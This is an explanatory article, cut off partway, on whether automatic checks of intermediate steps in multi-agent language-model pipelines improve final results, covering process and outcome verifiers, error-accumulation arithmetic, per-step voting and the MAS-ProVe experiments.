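# Checking the intermediate steps of multi-agent AI systems: does it improve results?

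## Multi-agent pipelines and the two kinds of check

A multi-agent system is a set of agents that pass messages to one another to produce a single result. Each agent is a language model called with its own role or context. It has instructions and usually some tools, such as a search engine. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes a commercial example. A lead agent plans the research and starts several subagents, which search in parallel and report back. The lead agent combines their findings, and another agent adds the citations.

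Dividing the work among agents lets a system handle more material than one model can hold in its context. But most agents then work from what another agent wrote, so an early mistake can spoil everything after it. One proposed remedy is to check the work automatically while it is under way. These checks cost money and are sometimes wrong, and it is an open question how much they add to a check on the finished result.

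### One wrong figure

Suppose a user asks how densely populated a district is, and four agents share the job. The planner decides to find the current population and the area, then divide the population by the area. The searcher returns 84,000 people and 120 square kilometres. The area is right, but the population comes from an old census, and the current figure is 96,000. The calculator divides and gets 700. The writer tells the user that the district has about 700 people per square kilometre, when the correct figure is 800.

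A step is one agent's output or action within a run, so this run has four steps. *MAS-ProVe* (Venkataramani, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses the word this way but also checks a larger unit, one full iteration of the whole system. Studies of single models often count each line of reasoning as a step. The transcript is the ordered record of the steps, and it may be complete or partial.

A verifier is whatever judges the system's work. In step checking, also called process verification, it judges intermediate steps before the run is finished. In outcome checking, it judges only the finished output.

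| Step | Output | Is it right? | What a verifier could compare it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Find current population and area, then divide | Yes | The user's question |
| Searcher | 84,000 people, 120 km² | Population out of date | The plan, and the source page |
| Calculator | 700 | Correct division of a wrong input | The two figures |
| Writer | "About 700 people per square kilometre" | Faithful to its input, and false | The question |

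The best place to catch this error is right after the searcher, while the figure and its source are still together. A verifier there can compare the census year on the page with the plan, which requires the current population. A check on the calculator alone would pass, because the division is correct. An outcome check receives only the question and a plausible number, without the year. It could repeat the search, but that would mean redoing most of the job.

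*The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) measured something close to this in a financial analysis pipeline where each agent received only the previous agent's text. Checking at the end lowered the survival rate of false claims from 60.7% to 58.4%. By then the intermediate agents had rewritten the claims and removed the details needed to test them. This design is harsh on outcome checks, which would have more evidence to work with if the pipeline kept the sources attached or gave the final verifier the whole transcript.

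### What can serve as a verifier

A judge is a language model prompted to assess or rank outputs. It needs no special training and can be asked almost any question, such as whether 84,000 is the figure the plan called for.

Reward models return a number instead. An outcome reward model scores a finished output, while a process reward model scores a partial solution. Some researchers train process reward models on labels that record whether the steps so far are correct. Others train them to estimate the chance of reaching a correct outcome from the current state, which is how Venkataramani and colleagues define the score. The two targets can differ for the same step. If the calculator in the example always looked up population figures again before dividing, the searcher's step would still be wrong, but the run would have a good chance of reaching a correct outcome.

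The remaining kind of verifier is an executable test or a rule. A rule might reject any population figure that lacks a census year, or whose year is not the latest. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that a program checks a condition, while a process reward model predicts a verdict and needs step-level labels to learn from. The weakness of rules is that they test only what somebody wrote down. *Maat* (2026), which proposes rule-based checks between agents, distinguishes a well-formed message from one that satisfies the terms of the task. A rule that checked only the form of a message would accept the figure 84,000 even if it were wrong for the task.

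How far a program can replace judgment depends on the field. In formal mathematics it can do so almost entirely. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) points to proof assistants such as Lean, which check proofs mechanically. A program could check the district's population only if it had access to an authoritative table, in which case the searcher should have used that table in the first place.

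A verifier is described by its catch rate, the share of wrong steps or outputs it flags, and its false alarm rate, the share of correct ones it flags. Neither rate means much alone, since a verifier that flags everything catches every error. A catch rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10% both sound respectable. But if a verifier with those rates checks 1,000 steps, of which 50 are wrong, it flags 40 wrong steps and 95 correct ones, so about 70% of its warnings are mistaken.

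### Three uses of a verdict

A verifier's verdict affects the result only if the system acts on it, and the simplest way to do so is to choose among candidates. In best-of-N, the system produces N candidates and keeps the one the verifier rates best, either at the end or at a single step. Suppose three searches return 84,000, 96,000 and 96,000, and the correct figure is 96,000. A good verifier picks it, but so does a majority vote (also called self-consistency), which takes the most common answer over several runs and needs no verifier. A selection method is therefore worth using only if it beats the vote. No selection method can exceed pass@k, the share of tasks that at least one of k attempts solves. For example, if all three searches land on the same outdated page, selection can't recover the correct figure.

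A verdict can also guide a search, in which the system scores partial transcripts, extends the promising ones and drops the rest. Venkataramani and colleagues generate three candidates at each decision point and continue from the best, and *MASPRM* (2025) trains a process reward model on multi-agent transcripts for this purpose. A single wrong verdict matters more here, because an early score that is too low removes a good line of work for the rest of the run.

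The system can instead send the work back for repair. A critic is a separate model that reviews the work and returns findings for the agent to act on, such as "this census is out of date". *AgentAsk* (2025) argues for a similar targeted request at the hand-off, before the next agent reuses the value. Repair can produce an answer that none of the candidates contained, but it can also replace a correct figure with a wrong one when the critic raises a false alarm.

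Failure attribution is the related task of identifying, after a run has failed, which agent and which step caused the failure. In this example, that is the searcher at step two. This helps developers fix the system but happens too late to correct the user's answer.

Running several agents and checking their work takes extra computation, which improves results on its own. Anthropic reports that token use alone (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write) explained 80% of the variance in performance on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web. A pipeline with a verifier may therefore do better just because it uses more computation. A fair comparison needs matched compute, meaning that every method uses the same number of tokens or model calls, or the same amount of money.

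### The question began with school mathematics

Researchers developed the distinction between judging steps and judging outcomes in work on single models. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) made the first comprehensive comparison of the two on a natural-language task in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. The DeepMind team trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers, and counted each line of a worked solution as a step. One version of the model learned to imitate human-written solutions, a form of process supervision, while another learned only from whether its final answer was right.

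Process supervision and outcome supervision led to nearly equal final-answer error rates. With a majority vote over 96 samples, the error rate was 22.3% under process supervision and 23.5% under outcome supervision. When an outcome reward model weighted the samples, the rates fell to 14.8% and 16.6%.

The reasoning differed much more. Human raters looked for faulty steps in solutions whose final answer was correct. They found at least one in 12.4% of the solutions from the model trained only on final answers, even with a reward model choosing among its samples, and in 3.8% of those from a model trained and selected with step-level scores. These numbers are rough because the raters often disagreed, but the step-level model had the lower rate whether the count included only errors that both raters marked (0.5% against 2.1%) or errors that either one marked (7.1% against 22.8%). One faulty solution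 correctly worked out that a man uses six face masks a day, then stated that "there are 2 days in a day", and so arrived at the right total for two days.

The outcome reward model was trained only on final-answer labels, yet its scores after each step agreed with human step labels 85% of the time and with the outcome labels only 77% of the time, so it had apparently learned to recognise bad steps. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers. They also tried choosing the best candidate after every step instead of ranking full solutions, and in early experiments this raised final-answer error by one to two percentage points. The paper mentions this result in only one sentence, but it is the part of the study closest to checking an agent's work mid-run.

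At OpenAI, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024) revisited the comparison in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, with a stronger base model, harder problems and far more human feedback, about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. One fixed model wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems from the MATH dataset, and each selection method picked one solution per problem. The process reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, the outcome reward model for 72.4% and majority vote for 69.6%. The process reward model's lead widened as the number of solutions per problem grew.

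Lightman and colleagues ranked whole solutions by multiplying the model's estimated probabilities that each step was correct. In the district example, invented scores of 0.95 for the planner, 0.40 for the searcher, 0.98 for the calculator and 0.97 for the writer give a product of 0.36. A run with the right population figure and a searcher score of 0.95 would get 0.86 and rank higher. One doubtful step is enough to give a whole run a low score, even when the other steps score well.

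The gap of almost six points can't be attributed to step supervision alone, because the two reward models were trained on different data. The outcome model's training set was about ten times larger, while the process model's was weighted towards convincing wrong solutions. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which the solutions were identical and only the labels differed. Training on step labels gave better results at every training set size. This is better evidence than the headline result, though the labels came from their large process reward model instead of people. It remains unclear why Uesato and colleagues found so little difference in final answers, since the base model, the amount of feedback and the difficulty of the problems all differed between the studies.

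Neither result transfers directly to a pipeline of agents. A single model wrote every step, and in the main comparisons the reward models used information about steps only to rank finished solutions. The equivalent in the district example would be to run all four agents many times and keep the transcript whose steps look soundest, which is different from stopping the figure of 84,000 before it reaches the calculator.

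### Two expectations about agents

Many researchers nevertheless expected step checking to matter more as pipelines grew. Venkataramani and colleagues give the usual reason, which is that the final result depends on the outputs of many sub-agents, so there are more places for it to fail. If each of n steps succeeds independently with probability p, the whole run succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 95% per step, that is 81% for four steps and 60% for ten. *Maat* accepts this formula only as an intuition, since real agents reuse earlier outputs and can amplify an early defect. There is also some evidence on where checks should go. In the role-specialised pipelines of *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025), the vast majority of unrecoverable failures began with a flawed plan in the first step.

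This reasoning establishes that early errors are harmful, but not that a verifier can recognise them. Venkataramani and colleagues added existing verifiers to six multi-agent systems and found no consistent improvement. To their knowledge, none of these verifiers had been trained on multi-agent transcripts.

The competing expectation is that intermediate steps are often the wrong thing to judge. Anthropic observes that agents starting from the same point may take different valid routes, with one consulting three sources and another ten. For agents that make lasting changes, such as to a database, it had more success evaluating the final state than analysing each turn. Its later guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, calls tests for a fixed sequence of tool calls too rigid and advises developers to "grade what the agent produced, not the path it took". A flight-booking agent, for example,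 should be judged on whether the reservation exists in the database, regardless of what it told the customer.

This advice is about tests during development, when the developer usually knows what a correct result looks like. A verifier in a live pipeline has no answer key, so an outcome check on the district's density would have little to examine beyond the sentence itself. The objection still applies to many step checks. For example, a rule that the searcher must consult the census bureau's website would raise a false alarm whenever the searcher found 96,000 in a statistical yearbook, while a rule that the figure must come from the latest census would avoid that problem.

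Anthropic does evaluate some of the process. The judge for its research system also scored whether agents used their tools sensibly, and for complex workflows the company recommends checking at a few points that specific changes have occurred. In the district example, that could mean checking the population figure when the searcher hands it over, but not how the searcher found it.

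## How errors accumulate, and how much a check can recover

If each agent is right with probability p, a run of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ, so a ten-step run with agents that are right 95% of the time succeeds 59.9% of the time. A verifier that sends bad steps back raises p by an amount that depends on how often it flags wrong steps, how often it flags right ones, and how well the agent does on the retry.

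### A check and one retry after every step

Suppose a verifier checks each step, the agent redoes each flagged step once, and the retry is not checked. The verifier flags a fraction c of wrong steps (the catch rate) and a fraction f of correct steps (the false alarm rate). A retry produces a correct step with probability r_w if the first attempt was wrong, and r_c if it was correct.

A step can then end up right in three ways. The agent is right and the verifier lets the step through, with probability p(1 − f). The agent is right, the verifier flags the step anyway and the retry is right again, with probability p·f·r_c. Or the agent is wrong, the verifier catches the error and the retry fixes it, with probability (1 − p)·c·r_w. The sum is

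step success = p(1 − f) + p·f·r_c + (1 − p)·c·r_w

This exceeds p, so that checking helps, only if

(1 − p)·c·r_w > p·f·(1 − r_c)

The left side represents the errors that the check repairs, and the right side represents the correct steps that it spoils. *Correction and Corruption* (2026) analyses language-model protocols with the same two rates: the share of wrong answers that an operation corrects (here c·r_w) and the share of correct answers that it corrupts (here f·(1 − r_c)). The condition is harder to meet when agents are more accurate. At p = 0.95, there are 19 correct steps for every wrong one, so the correction rate must be more than 19 times the corruption rate.

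This condition is often easy to meet. If a retry is a fresh attempt, as good as the first, then r_w and r_c both equal p and the condition reduces to c > f. Any verifier that flags a larger share of wrong steps than of right ones then improves accuracy, leaving cost aside. The condition can be harder to meet when the retry is influenced by what came before. A searcher that opened the old census page once may open it again, which lowers r_w. A critic's mistaken complaint may lead the agent to drop a correct figure, which lowers r_c.

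### Worked cases

The table applies the formula to ten-step pipelines with p = 0.95. The rates are invented. In the last two rows, a single verifier checks the finished run and can trigger one complete rerun, so the formula uses the whole run's success rate, 59.9%, for each of p, r_w and r_c.

| Pipeline | Run succeeds | Agent calls, on average | Verifier calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 59.9% | 10 | 0 |
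| Step check, c = 0.6, f = 0.1, both retries 0.95 | 76.6% | 11.25 | 10 |
| Step check, c = 0.3, f = 0.1, r_w = 0.3, r_c = 0.95 | 59.7% | 11.1 | 10 |
| End check, c = 0.6, f = 0.1 | 71.9% | 13.0 | 1 |
| End check, c = 0.95, f = 0.02 | 82.2% | 13.9 | 1 |

The weak step check does slightly worse than no check. Out of 1,000 steps, 50 are wrong. The verifier catches 15 of these, and the retries fix 4.5. But it also flags 95 of the 950 correct steps, and the retries spoil 4.75. The better step check depends on agents keeping correct answers that the verifier wrongly flags. If they gave up half of those answers (r_c = 0.5), its result would fall from 76.6% to 48.9%.

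More rounds of checking don't make the weak check useful. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) extends this kind of calculation to a single model that revises its answer repeatedly. If the correction and corruption rates stay constant, accuracy converges on the correction rate divided by the sum of the two. For the weak step check, that limit is 94.7%, just under the agent's unaided accuracy. For the better check, it is 99.1%, provided that each round gives the verifier an independent chance to catch what it missed before.

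With equal rates, checking every step beats checking only the end, by 76.6% to 71.9%. But an end check with a 95% catch rate beats both, so how good a verifier is can matter more than where it is placed. Whether an end check can reach that rate depends on the task. A thorough test suite might come close for a program, but the finished sentence about the district's density contains almost nothing a verifier could use to find an error.

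The two methods also differ in cost. The better step check makes ten verifier calls and causes 1.25 retries per run on average. The end check with the same rates makes one verifier call, but it flags 30% of runs, and each rerun repeats all ten steps. If a verifier call costs as much as an agent call, the average totals, including the ten original agent calls, are 21.25 calls for step checking and 14 for end checking. Step checking is cheaper if a verifier call costs less than about a fifth of an agent call, or if the end verifier has to read the whole transcript and so costs as much as ten step checks.

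Limiting the system to one retry also favours step checking. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) shows that when a system retries until the verifier accepts, the chance of committing a wrong step is the share of accepted attempts that are wrong, and the expected number of attempts is one divided by the acceptance rate. With c = 0.6 and f = 0.1, the verifier accepts 87.5% of attempts at a step, and 2.3% of the accepted steps are wrong. The ten-step run then succeeds 79.4% of the time and takes about 11.4 agent calls and 11.4 checks. Applying the same rule to whole runs gives 77.1%, with 14.3 agent calls and 1.4 checks. Unlimited retries therefore remove most of the advantage of checking each step, and checking only at the end costs about a third less if an agent call and a check cost the same.

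All of this assumes that an end check can order a rerun, but the one in *The Hallucination Snowball* couldn't. The experiment put identical numeric checks either after the fourth and last agent or after every hand-off, and only the hand-off checks could pass a correction to a later agent. With checks at every hand-off, 16.2% of false claims survived, against 58.4% with the end check. The share of reports free of false claims rose from 20.0% to 68.6%. This is strong evidence that correcting errors early works better than only detecting them late, but weaker evidence about the timing of checks, because the end check couldn't trigger a retry. The hand-off checks were also unusually precise, with one mistaken intervention in 266, but the reports' average quality rating still fell from 4.16 without checks to 3.93 with them, on a five-point scale.

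### What the arithmetic assumes

The formula assumes that every step is equally hard and that errors are independent, but real tasks vary in difficulty. If agents never failed on half of the tasks and got each step right 90% of the time on the other half, the average success rate per step would still be 95%, but 67.4% of ten-step runs would succeed instead of 59.9%. The errors would be concentrated in fewer runs, so a check would have fewer failed runs to recover.

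Uneven difficulty also affects where a check is worth having. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) presents a theoretical model of when multi-agent systems help, in which the gain from a check is roughly proportional to the error rate at that step. In this model, an agent's errors become more likely as its context grows, so checks help most late in a single agent's run, or at the end of each agent's portion when several agents divide the work.

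The most doubtful assumption is that the verifier's errors are independent of the agent's. A verifier built on the same model may accept the same wrong answer. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* represents this by multiplying the catch rate by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their errors, so a nominal catch rate of 0.6 with a correlation of 0.5 becomes 0.3. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models an extreme version, in which a shared failure raises each worker's chance of error from 20% to 80% in a tenth of cases. A verifier that is wrong in all of those cases and in 2% of the others leaves 11.8% of answers wrong even if it checks everything, compared with 11.6% for a majority vote among the workers with no verifier.

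The formula also assumes that later agents cannot repair earlier mistakes and that each error has only one chance of being caught. A different model relaxes these assumptions.

### Inherited errors and new ones

Anand and Singh (2026), in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*, study a mean-field model, which tracks the average share of corrupted outputs instead of following each agent. At every step an agent makes a new error with probability g. If it doesn't, it still passes on any error in its input, unless a check catches that error, with probability ρ (here a catch rate, not a correlation). If m is the share of corrupted inputs, the share of corrupted outputs is

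g + (1 − g)(1 − ρ)m

The check acts only on what the agent receives. With perfect checking (ρ = 1) the second term vanishes and g remains, because nothing has examined the error that the agent has just made. In a long chain the corrupted share settles at g/(g + ρ − gρ), whatever the length. The exact values for g = 10%, starting from a clean input, show how quickly this happens:

| Steps | No check | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.6 |
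|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 5 | 41.0% | 28.8% | 15.5% |
| 25 | 92.8% | 35.7% | 15.6% |
| 100 | 100% | 35.7% | 15.6% |

In the model, even a poor check prevents collapse in a long chain. With g = 5% and ρ = 0.6, 8.1% of outputs are wrong after ten steps, compared with 23.4% of runs in the worked case above that used a step check with the same catch rate. The model does better because each agent has a new opportunity to catch old errors, and catching an error always removes it. In the worked cases, each error is checked only once and stays if that check misses it. Real pipelines probably fall between the two, since later agents can catch old errors only while the evidence against them survives. The model is also a reason to add a check on the final agent's output in any pipeline that checks only incoming work.

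Anand and Singh use the recursion to decide when a check is worth its cost. A more expensive check is justified if its extra cost is at most λ(1 − g)μ times the improvement in catch rate, where λ is the cost of a corrupted output and μ is the chance that the input is already corrupted. Suppose a corrupted output costs 100 units and g is 5%. Going from no check to one that catches 60% is worth 11.4 units when 20% of inputs are corrupted, and 1.14 units when 2% are. The same check can therefore be worth its cost late in a pipeline but not near the start, where fewer inputs are corrupted.

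The "hidden tool degradation" in the title occurs when a check that uses few resources relies on a tool, such as a program that runs tests, and the tool breaks without anyone noticing. The system gets only a noisy warning sign and must decide whether to switch to a more robust check that uses more resources. In one simulated scenario, switching in response to the warning left 13.7% of outputs corrupted, compared with 18.3% for the best fixed mixture of checks using the same total resources. Switching gave no advantage when the warning carried no information or when the same check was best whether or not the tool was working.

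These simulations use hand-set rates, and Anand and Singh say the results are not evidence about deployed systems. The model also leaves out false alarms, which are the source of harm under the break-even condition, so it can't be used to identify a check that makes results worse.

### Voting on every step

A system can also test a step by repeating it and voting on the answers. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that does this at every step and has no separate verifier. MAKER was tested on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. It solved the 20-disk version, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake.

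In MAKER each agent makes one move. The system samples answers to the same step until one answer has k more votes than any other, then passes the resulting position to the next agent. It throws away answers that are too long or in the wrong format, because these tend to come from confused reasoning. If a correct answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong alternative, the vote picks the correct one with probability

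1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

and a task of s steps succeeds with that probability raised to the power s. At an illustrative error rate of one in 1,000, a run of a million steps without voting is certain to fail for all practical purposes. A lead of two votes gives about a 35% chance of a perfect run and a lead of three about 99.9%. Meyerson and colleagues used three, with the small model gpt-4.1-mini. The lead required grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

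By the same formula, voting with p = 0.95 and a lead of two votes would succeed in 97.3% of runs of the ten-step pipeline, using about 22 agent calls per run. The better step check achieved 76.6% with about 21 calls in total. Voting on blocks of several moves takes more computation than voting on single moves, because whole sequences have to match. With 95% accuracy per move and the same lead, blocks of ten take 1.6 times as much computation, and blocks of a hundred about 160 times as much.

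Towers of Hanoi suits this method unusually well. Every prompt contained the strategy, so no agent had to plan. Each step had one correct answer, so the system could compare answers by exact match, and an agent needed only the current position and the previous move as context. The steps were about equally difficult, and the error rate stayed stable as the number of disks grew. The researchers could also measure p and choose k in advance, because they knew the right answers. They describe the experiment as a test of execution and leave the harder problem of devising a strategy to future work.

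Most importantly, the errors were nearly independent. When Meyerson and colleagues ran gpt-4.1-mini twice on 10,000 sampled steps, no step went wrong both times. Even so, one step in the full run needed 18 rounds of voting. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026), which applies ideas from error-correcting codes to agents, likewise attributes MAKER's success to combining tiny steps with redundancy at each one.

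Voting can make results worse without that independence. *LEAD* (2026) compared Towers of Hanoi with Checkers Jumping, another puzzle, in which most steps are easy but a few are very hard. On some of the hard steps, OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5.2 were consistently wrong more than half the time. If each vote has a 40% chance of being correct and all the wrong votes go to the same answer, requiring a three-vote lead selects the correct answer 23% of the time, and requiring a five-vote lead selects it only 12% of the time. The hard steps often differed between models, so votes from several models might help where more votes from one model can't.

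Agreement among workers is also weak evidence that an answer is right when they can fail for a shared reason. In the model in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, a majority vote is wrong 1.96% of the time if workers err independently. If a shared failure occurs in 10% of cases, and each worker has a 90% chance of being wrong in those cases, then even unanimous votes are wrong 24% of the time.

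### Error amplification in different structures

The formulas so far describe chains. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) measured errors in other arrangements of agents. They tested 260 combinations of model, structure and benchmark, using six benchmarks that covered tasks such as web research, financial analysis and software repair. In the independent structure, agents work separately and an aggregator joins their outputs without comparing them. In the centralised structure, an orchestrator assigns the work and cross-checks the results. In the decentralised structure, agents debate with one another. The hybrid structure has a central orchestrator but also lets agents message one another.

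| Structure | Trace-level error amplification | Average success | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 7.2 |
| Independent | 17.2 | 37.0% | 11.4 |
| Decentralised | 7.8 | 47.7% | 26.1 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45.2% | 44.3 |
| Centralised | 4.4 | 46.3% | 27.7 |

The first column shows what Kim and colleagues call trace-level amplification, the extra computational work that arises from coordination failures, estimated from the tokens in the transcripts. A factor of 17.2 therefore does not mean 17 times as many failures, which would be impossible when a single agent already fails on more than half of the tasks. Their task-level measure, the failure rate of the multi-agent system divided by that of a single agent, is only about 1.1 to 1.3. The average success rates in the table imply even lower ratios, from 0.98 for the decentralised structure to 1.18 for the independent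 one.

Some evidence suggests that cross-checking removes errors. Compared with a single agent, the structures where agents or an orchestrator reviewed the work had factual error rates that were 22.7% lower on average, while the independent structure's rate was 4.6% higher. Coordination also introduced errors, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, at rates of 1.8% in the centralised structure and 12.4% in the hybrid. Fewer factual errors did not reliably mean more completed tasks. Compared with a single agent, the centralised structure raised success by 80.8% in financial analysis but lowered it by 50.3% in a Minecraft planning task whose steps must be done in order.

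Amplification also explained little of the difference between systems. In the study's regression, its main effect on success was close to zero (p = 0.66) once the other measures of coordination were included. It is also unclear whether the systems used equal compute. Kim and colleagues state that they matched total reasoning tokens, but this is hard to reconcile with their finding that the centralised structure had almost the same success rate as a single agent and less than a third as many successes per 1,000 tokens.

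The comparison also does not isolate the effect of checking. The centralised orchestrator divides the task, reviews the findings and combines them, while the independent structure has no vote or comparison. To measure what the review contributes, an experiment would have to keep the orchestrator and remove only its cross-checks.

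## Choosing among candidate steps with general-purpose verifiers

Nobody knows a verifier's catch rate and false alarm rate in advance for a real pipeline, but an experiment can measure whether adding one improves the final answers. *MAS-ProVe* is the broadest direct test of this kind. Venkataramani and colleagues used verifiers only to choose among candidates, not to stop runs or send work back for repair. The detailed scores come from the February 2026 preprint. ICML, a major machine-learning conference, accepted the paper that year, and the paper's conference slides draw the same conclusions.

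### Three candidates at every decision

At each decision point, the system makes the same model call three times with the same input. The verifier ranks the three outputs, and the system adds the top-ranked one to the transcript and continues from there. It never goes back to the other two. In the district example, the planner would write three plans and the verifier would keep one. The searcher would then run three searches based on that plan, and so on down to the writer.

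The study ranks candidates at two levels. Agent-level checking ranks the outputs of each agent call. Iteration-level checking runs a full pass of the system three times and ranks the passes. What counts as a full pass depends on the system.

All three candidates come from the same model with the same input, so a verifier that picked at random would score the same on average as the unchecked system. If a verifier scores lower, either the difference is due to chance or the verifier tends to prefer worse candidates. Comparing a verifier with the unchecked system doesn't show whether a majority vote over three runs, which takes about as much compute, would have done equally well.

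| System | How it works | Average steps per run |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Two agents answer separately, then revise after reading each other's answers, over three rounds | 6 agent calls |
| AFlow | A search on practice questions assembles a workflow from ready-made operations, which then stays fixed | 5.2 |
| ADAS | A model writes designs for agents as code, and the design chosen on practice questions stays fixed | 11.1 |
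| MaAS | The system selects a set of agents for each question from a larger pool | 4.8 |
| DyLAN | Four agents exchange messages over up to four rounds, and the links between them change with the question | 4.4 |
| MAS-Zero | A model designs a new system for each question, without practice questions | 21.6 |

Every agent ran on GPT-5-mini, OpenAI's small 2025 model. Two of the benchmarks are the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, with 30 questions each. AFlow, ADAS and MaAS needed some questions for tuning, so their AIME scores cover the remaining 24. The third benchmark consists of 103 information-extraction questions from GAIA, a test for general assistants. About 90% of these need a tool such as web search, and the agents could search with DuckDuckGo. Each configuration ran three times.

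In the main experiment, the judge was again GPT-5-mini, prompted to give an explanation and then rank the candidates by correctness, quality of reasoning, completeness and consistency. The outcome reward model was Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on preferences between answers. The process reward model was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on mathematical reasoning. All three received the candidate steps and the full transcript up to that point.

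### Judges mostly helped, and the process reward model mostly didn't

Six systems, three benchmarks, two levels and three verifiers give 108 results. Of these, 67 are higher than the unchecked system's score, 40 are lower and one is equal. The counts and averages in the next table are calculated from the published scores.

| Verifier | Results above the unchecked system | Average change, in points | Largest gain | Largest loss |
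|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 29 of 36 | +4.1 | +12.2 (MAS-Zero, AIME 2024) | −8.5 (Debate, AIME 2025) |
| Outcome reward model | 22 of 36 | +1.4 | +11.4 (ADAS, AIME 2024) | −12.9 (AFlow, AIME 2024) |
| Process reward model | 16 of 36, and one tie | −1.5 | +8.5 (AFlow, AIME 2024) | −15.6 (MAS-Zero, AIME 2025) |

The largest gain was on GAIA, where AFlow's score rose from 11.50% to 21.68% with a judge at the agent level. With the process reward model at the same level, MAS-Zero had the largest drop, from 35.56% to 20.00% on AIME 2025, a loss of between four and five questions out of 30. The judge was the best of the three verifiers in 24 of the 36 settings.

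Venkataramani and colleagues' finding of no consistent improvement holds for the 108 results taken together, but these combine one verifier that usually helped, the judge, with another that usually didn't. The judge's 29 successes are weaker evidence than 29 independent ones would be, because all the results for one system on one benchmark are compared with the same score without a verifier. If that score was low by chance, every verifier looks better. The samples are also small, so a single AIME question changes a score by three or four points.

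Checking also helped some systems far more often than others. It raised the score in 17 of 18 cases for MaAS and 16 of 18 for ADAS, but in only 4 of 18 for Debate. One possible reason is that Debate's agents already read each other's answers and revise their own, which may leave fewer errors for an outside verifier to catch. This can't be the whole explanation, because a verifier that merely duplicated this checking would leave the score unchanged, and the process reward model lowered Debate's score in all six cases.

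### Why reward models may misjudge agent messages

The process reward model was trained on mathematics, the subject of two of the three benchmarks. Yet on average it lowered scores about as much on AIME, a mathematics benchmark (−1.5 points), as on GAIA, which isn't one (−1.3 points). Training on the subject evidently wasn't enough to improve results.

The messages themselves are a more likely cause. Venkataramani and colleagues point out that reward models, especially process reward models, are usually trained on the work of a single solver, in which each line continues the one before. In a multi-agent transcript, one message may criticise another agent's answer and the next may contain code. One operation in the AFlow workflow printed in the study must return only a whole number, to confirm that an earlier answer was right. The study's software also stores the transcript as a numbered record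 in JSON, a data format for programs, which looks nothing like a worked solution.

A score that estimates the chance of eventual success also depends on who does the rest of the work. An algebra mistake in the second line of a lone solver's work probably ruins the solution, but if an agent makes the same mistake in the first round of a debate, the other agent may point it out in the second. An agent can also find the right value and have the next agent ignore it. A model trained only on the work of lone solvers has had no opportunity to learn either pattern.

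The outcome reward model has a different mismatch, because it was trained to score complete replies to users. In the district example, a good plan contains no population density, so a candidate that skipped the planning and stated "about 700 people per square kilometre" would look more like a complete reply. The judge has a similar problem, because its prompt covers the correctness of the final answer and the completeness of the solution even when the candidate is an intermediate step. However, it can at least infer from the text that the planner is supposed to produce a plan.

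These explanations are plausible, but the judge may simply have done better because it was a stronger model, and the experiment doesn't rule this out. GPT-5-mini is a reasoning model that writes out an explanation before it ranks, whereas the two reward models are much smaller and return only a number. A fair test of verifier type would need models of similar ability. The mismatch also doesn't always prevent gains, since the same process reward model raised the score of MaAS in all six cases, by 4.4 points on average, compared with 5.6 for the judge. If unfamiliar messages are the main problem, the obvious remedy is to train the scorer on multi-agent transcripts, as *MASPRM* does.

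### A smaller judge and a trained one

The agent-level experiment also used two other judges, GPT-4o-mini and FARE-20B. GPT-4o-mini is an older and weaker OpenAI model. FARE-20B is a 20-billion-parameter model that Salesforce researchers trained specifically to evaluate answers, starting from the open-weight model gpt-oss-20B. Two of FARE's developers also co-wrote *MAS-ProVe*.

Averaged over the six systems and three benchmarks, the score without checking was 47.0%. It rose to 49.9% with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, 51.8% with GPT-5-mini and 52.6% with FARE-20B. FARE-20B, which was trained for evaluation, did better than GPT-5-mini in 12 of the 18 comparisons. On AIME 2024, for example, MAS-Zero scored 51.1% with FARE-20B and 47.8% with GPT-5-mini. On GAIA, however, AFlow scored 16.6% with FARE-20B and 21.7% with GPT-5-mini. Training a judge for evaluation therefore seems to help a little,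 and it lets a fairly small model match a stronger general-purpose one.

Venkataramani and colleagues observe that the performance of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini differs much less when they judge steps than when they solve tasks. They suggest that judging an agent's step takes less ability than producing it. If so, cheap models could supervise stronger ones.

The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the design keeps the gap between the judges small regardless of their ability. Both judges choose among candidates that GPT-5-mini wrote, so even choosing at random would score about 47%. GPT-4o-mini improved on that by 2.9 points and GPT-5-mini by 4.9, so the weaker judge provided about 60% of the stronger judge's benefit. The judge's ability clearly matters, though the weaker judge may still be worth using if it costs much less.

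Models tend to favour their own writing, and this self-preference could bias the judge when GPT-5-mini is both agent and judge. It is less of a problem here than in most evaluations because all three candidates come from the same model, and a general preference for that model's style gives none of them an advantage. Errors that the agent and judge share are a bigger concern because they lower the effective catch rate.

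### Weaker systems gained more

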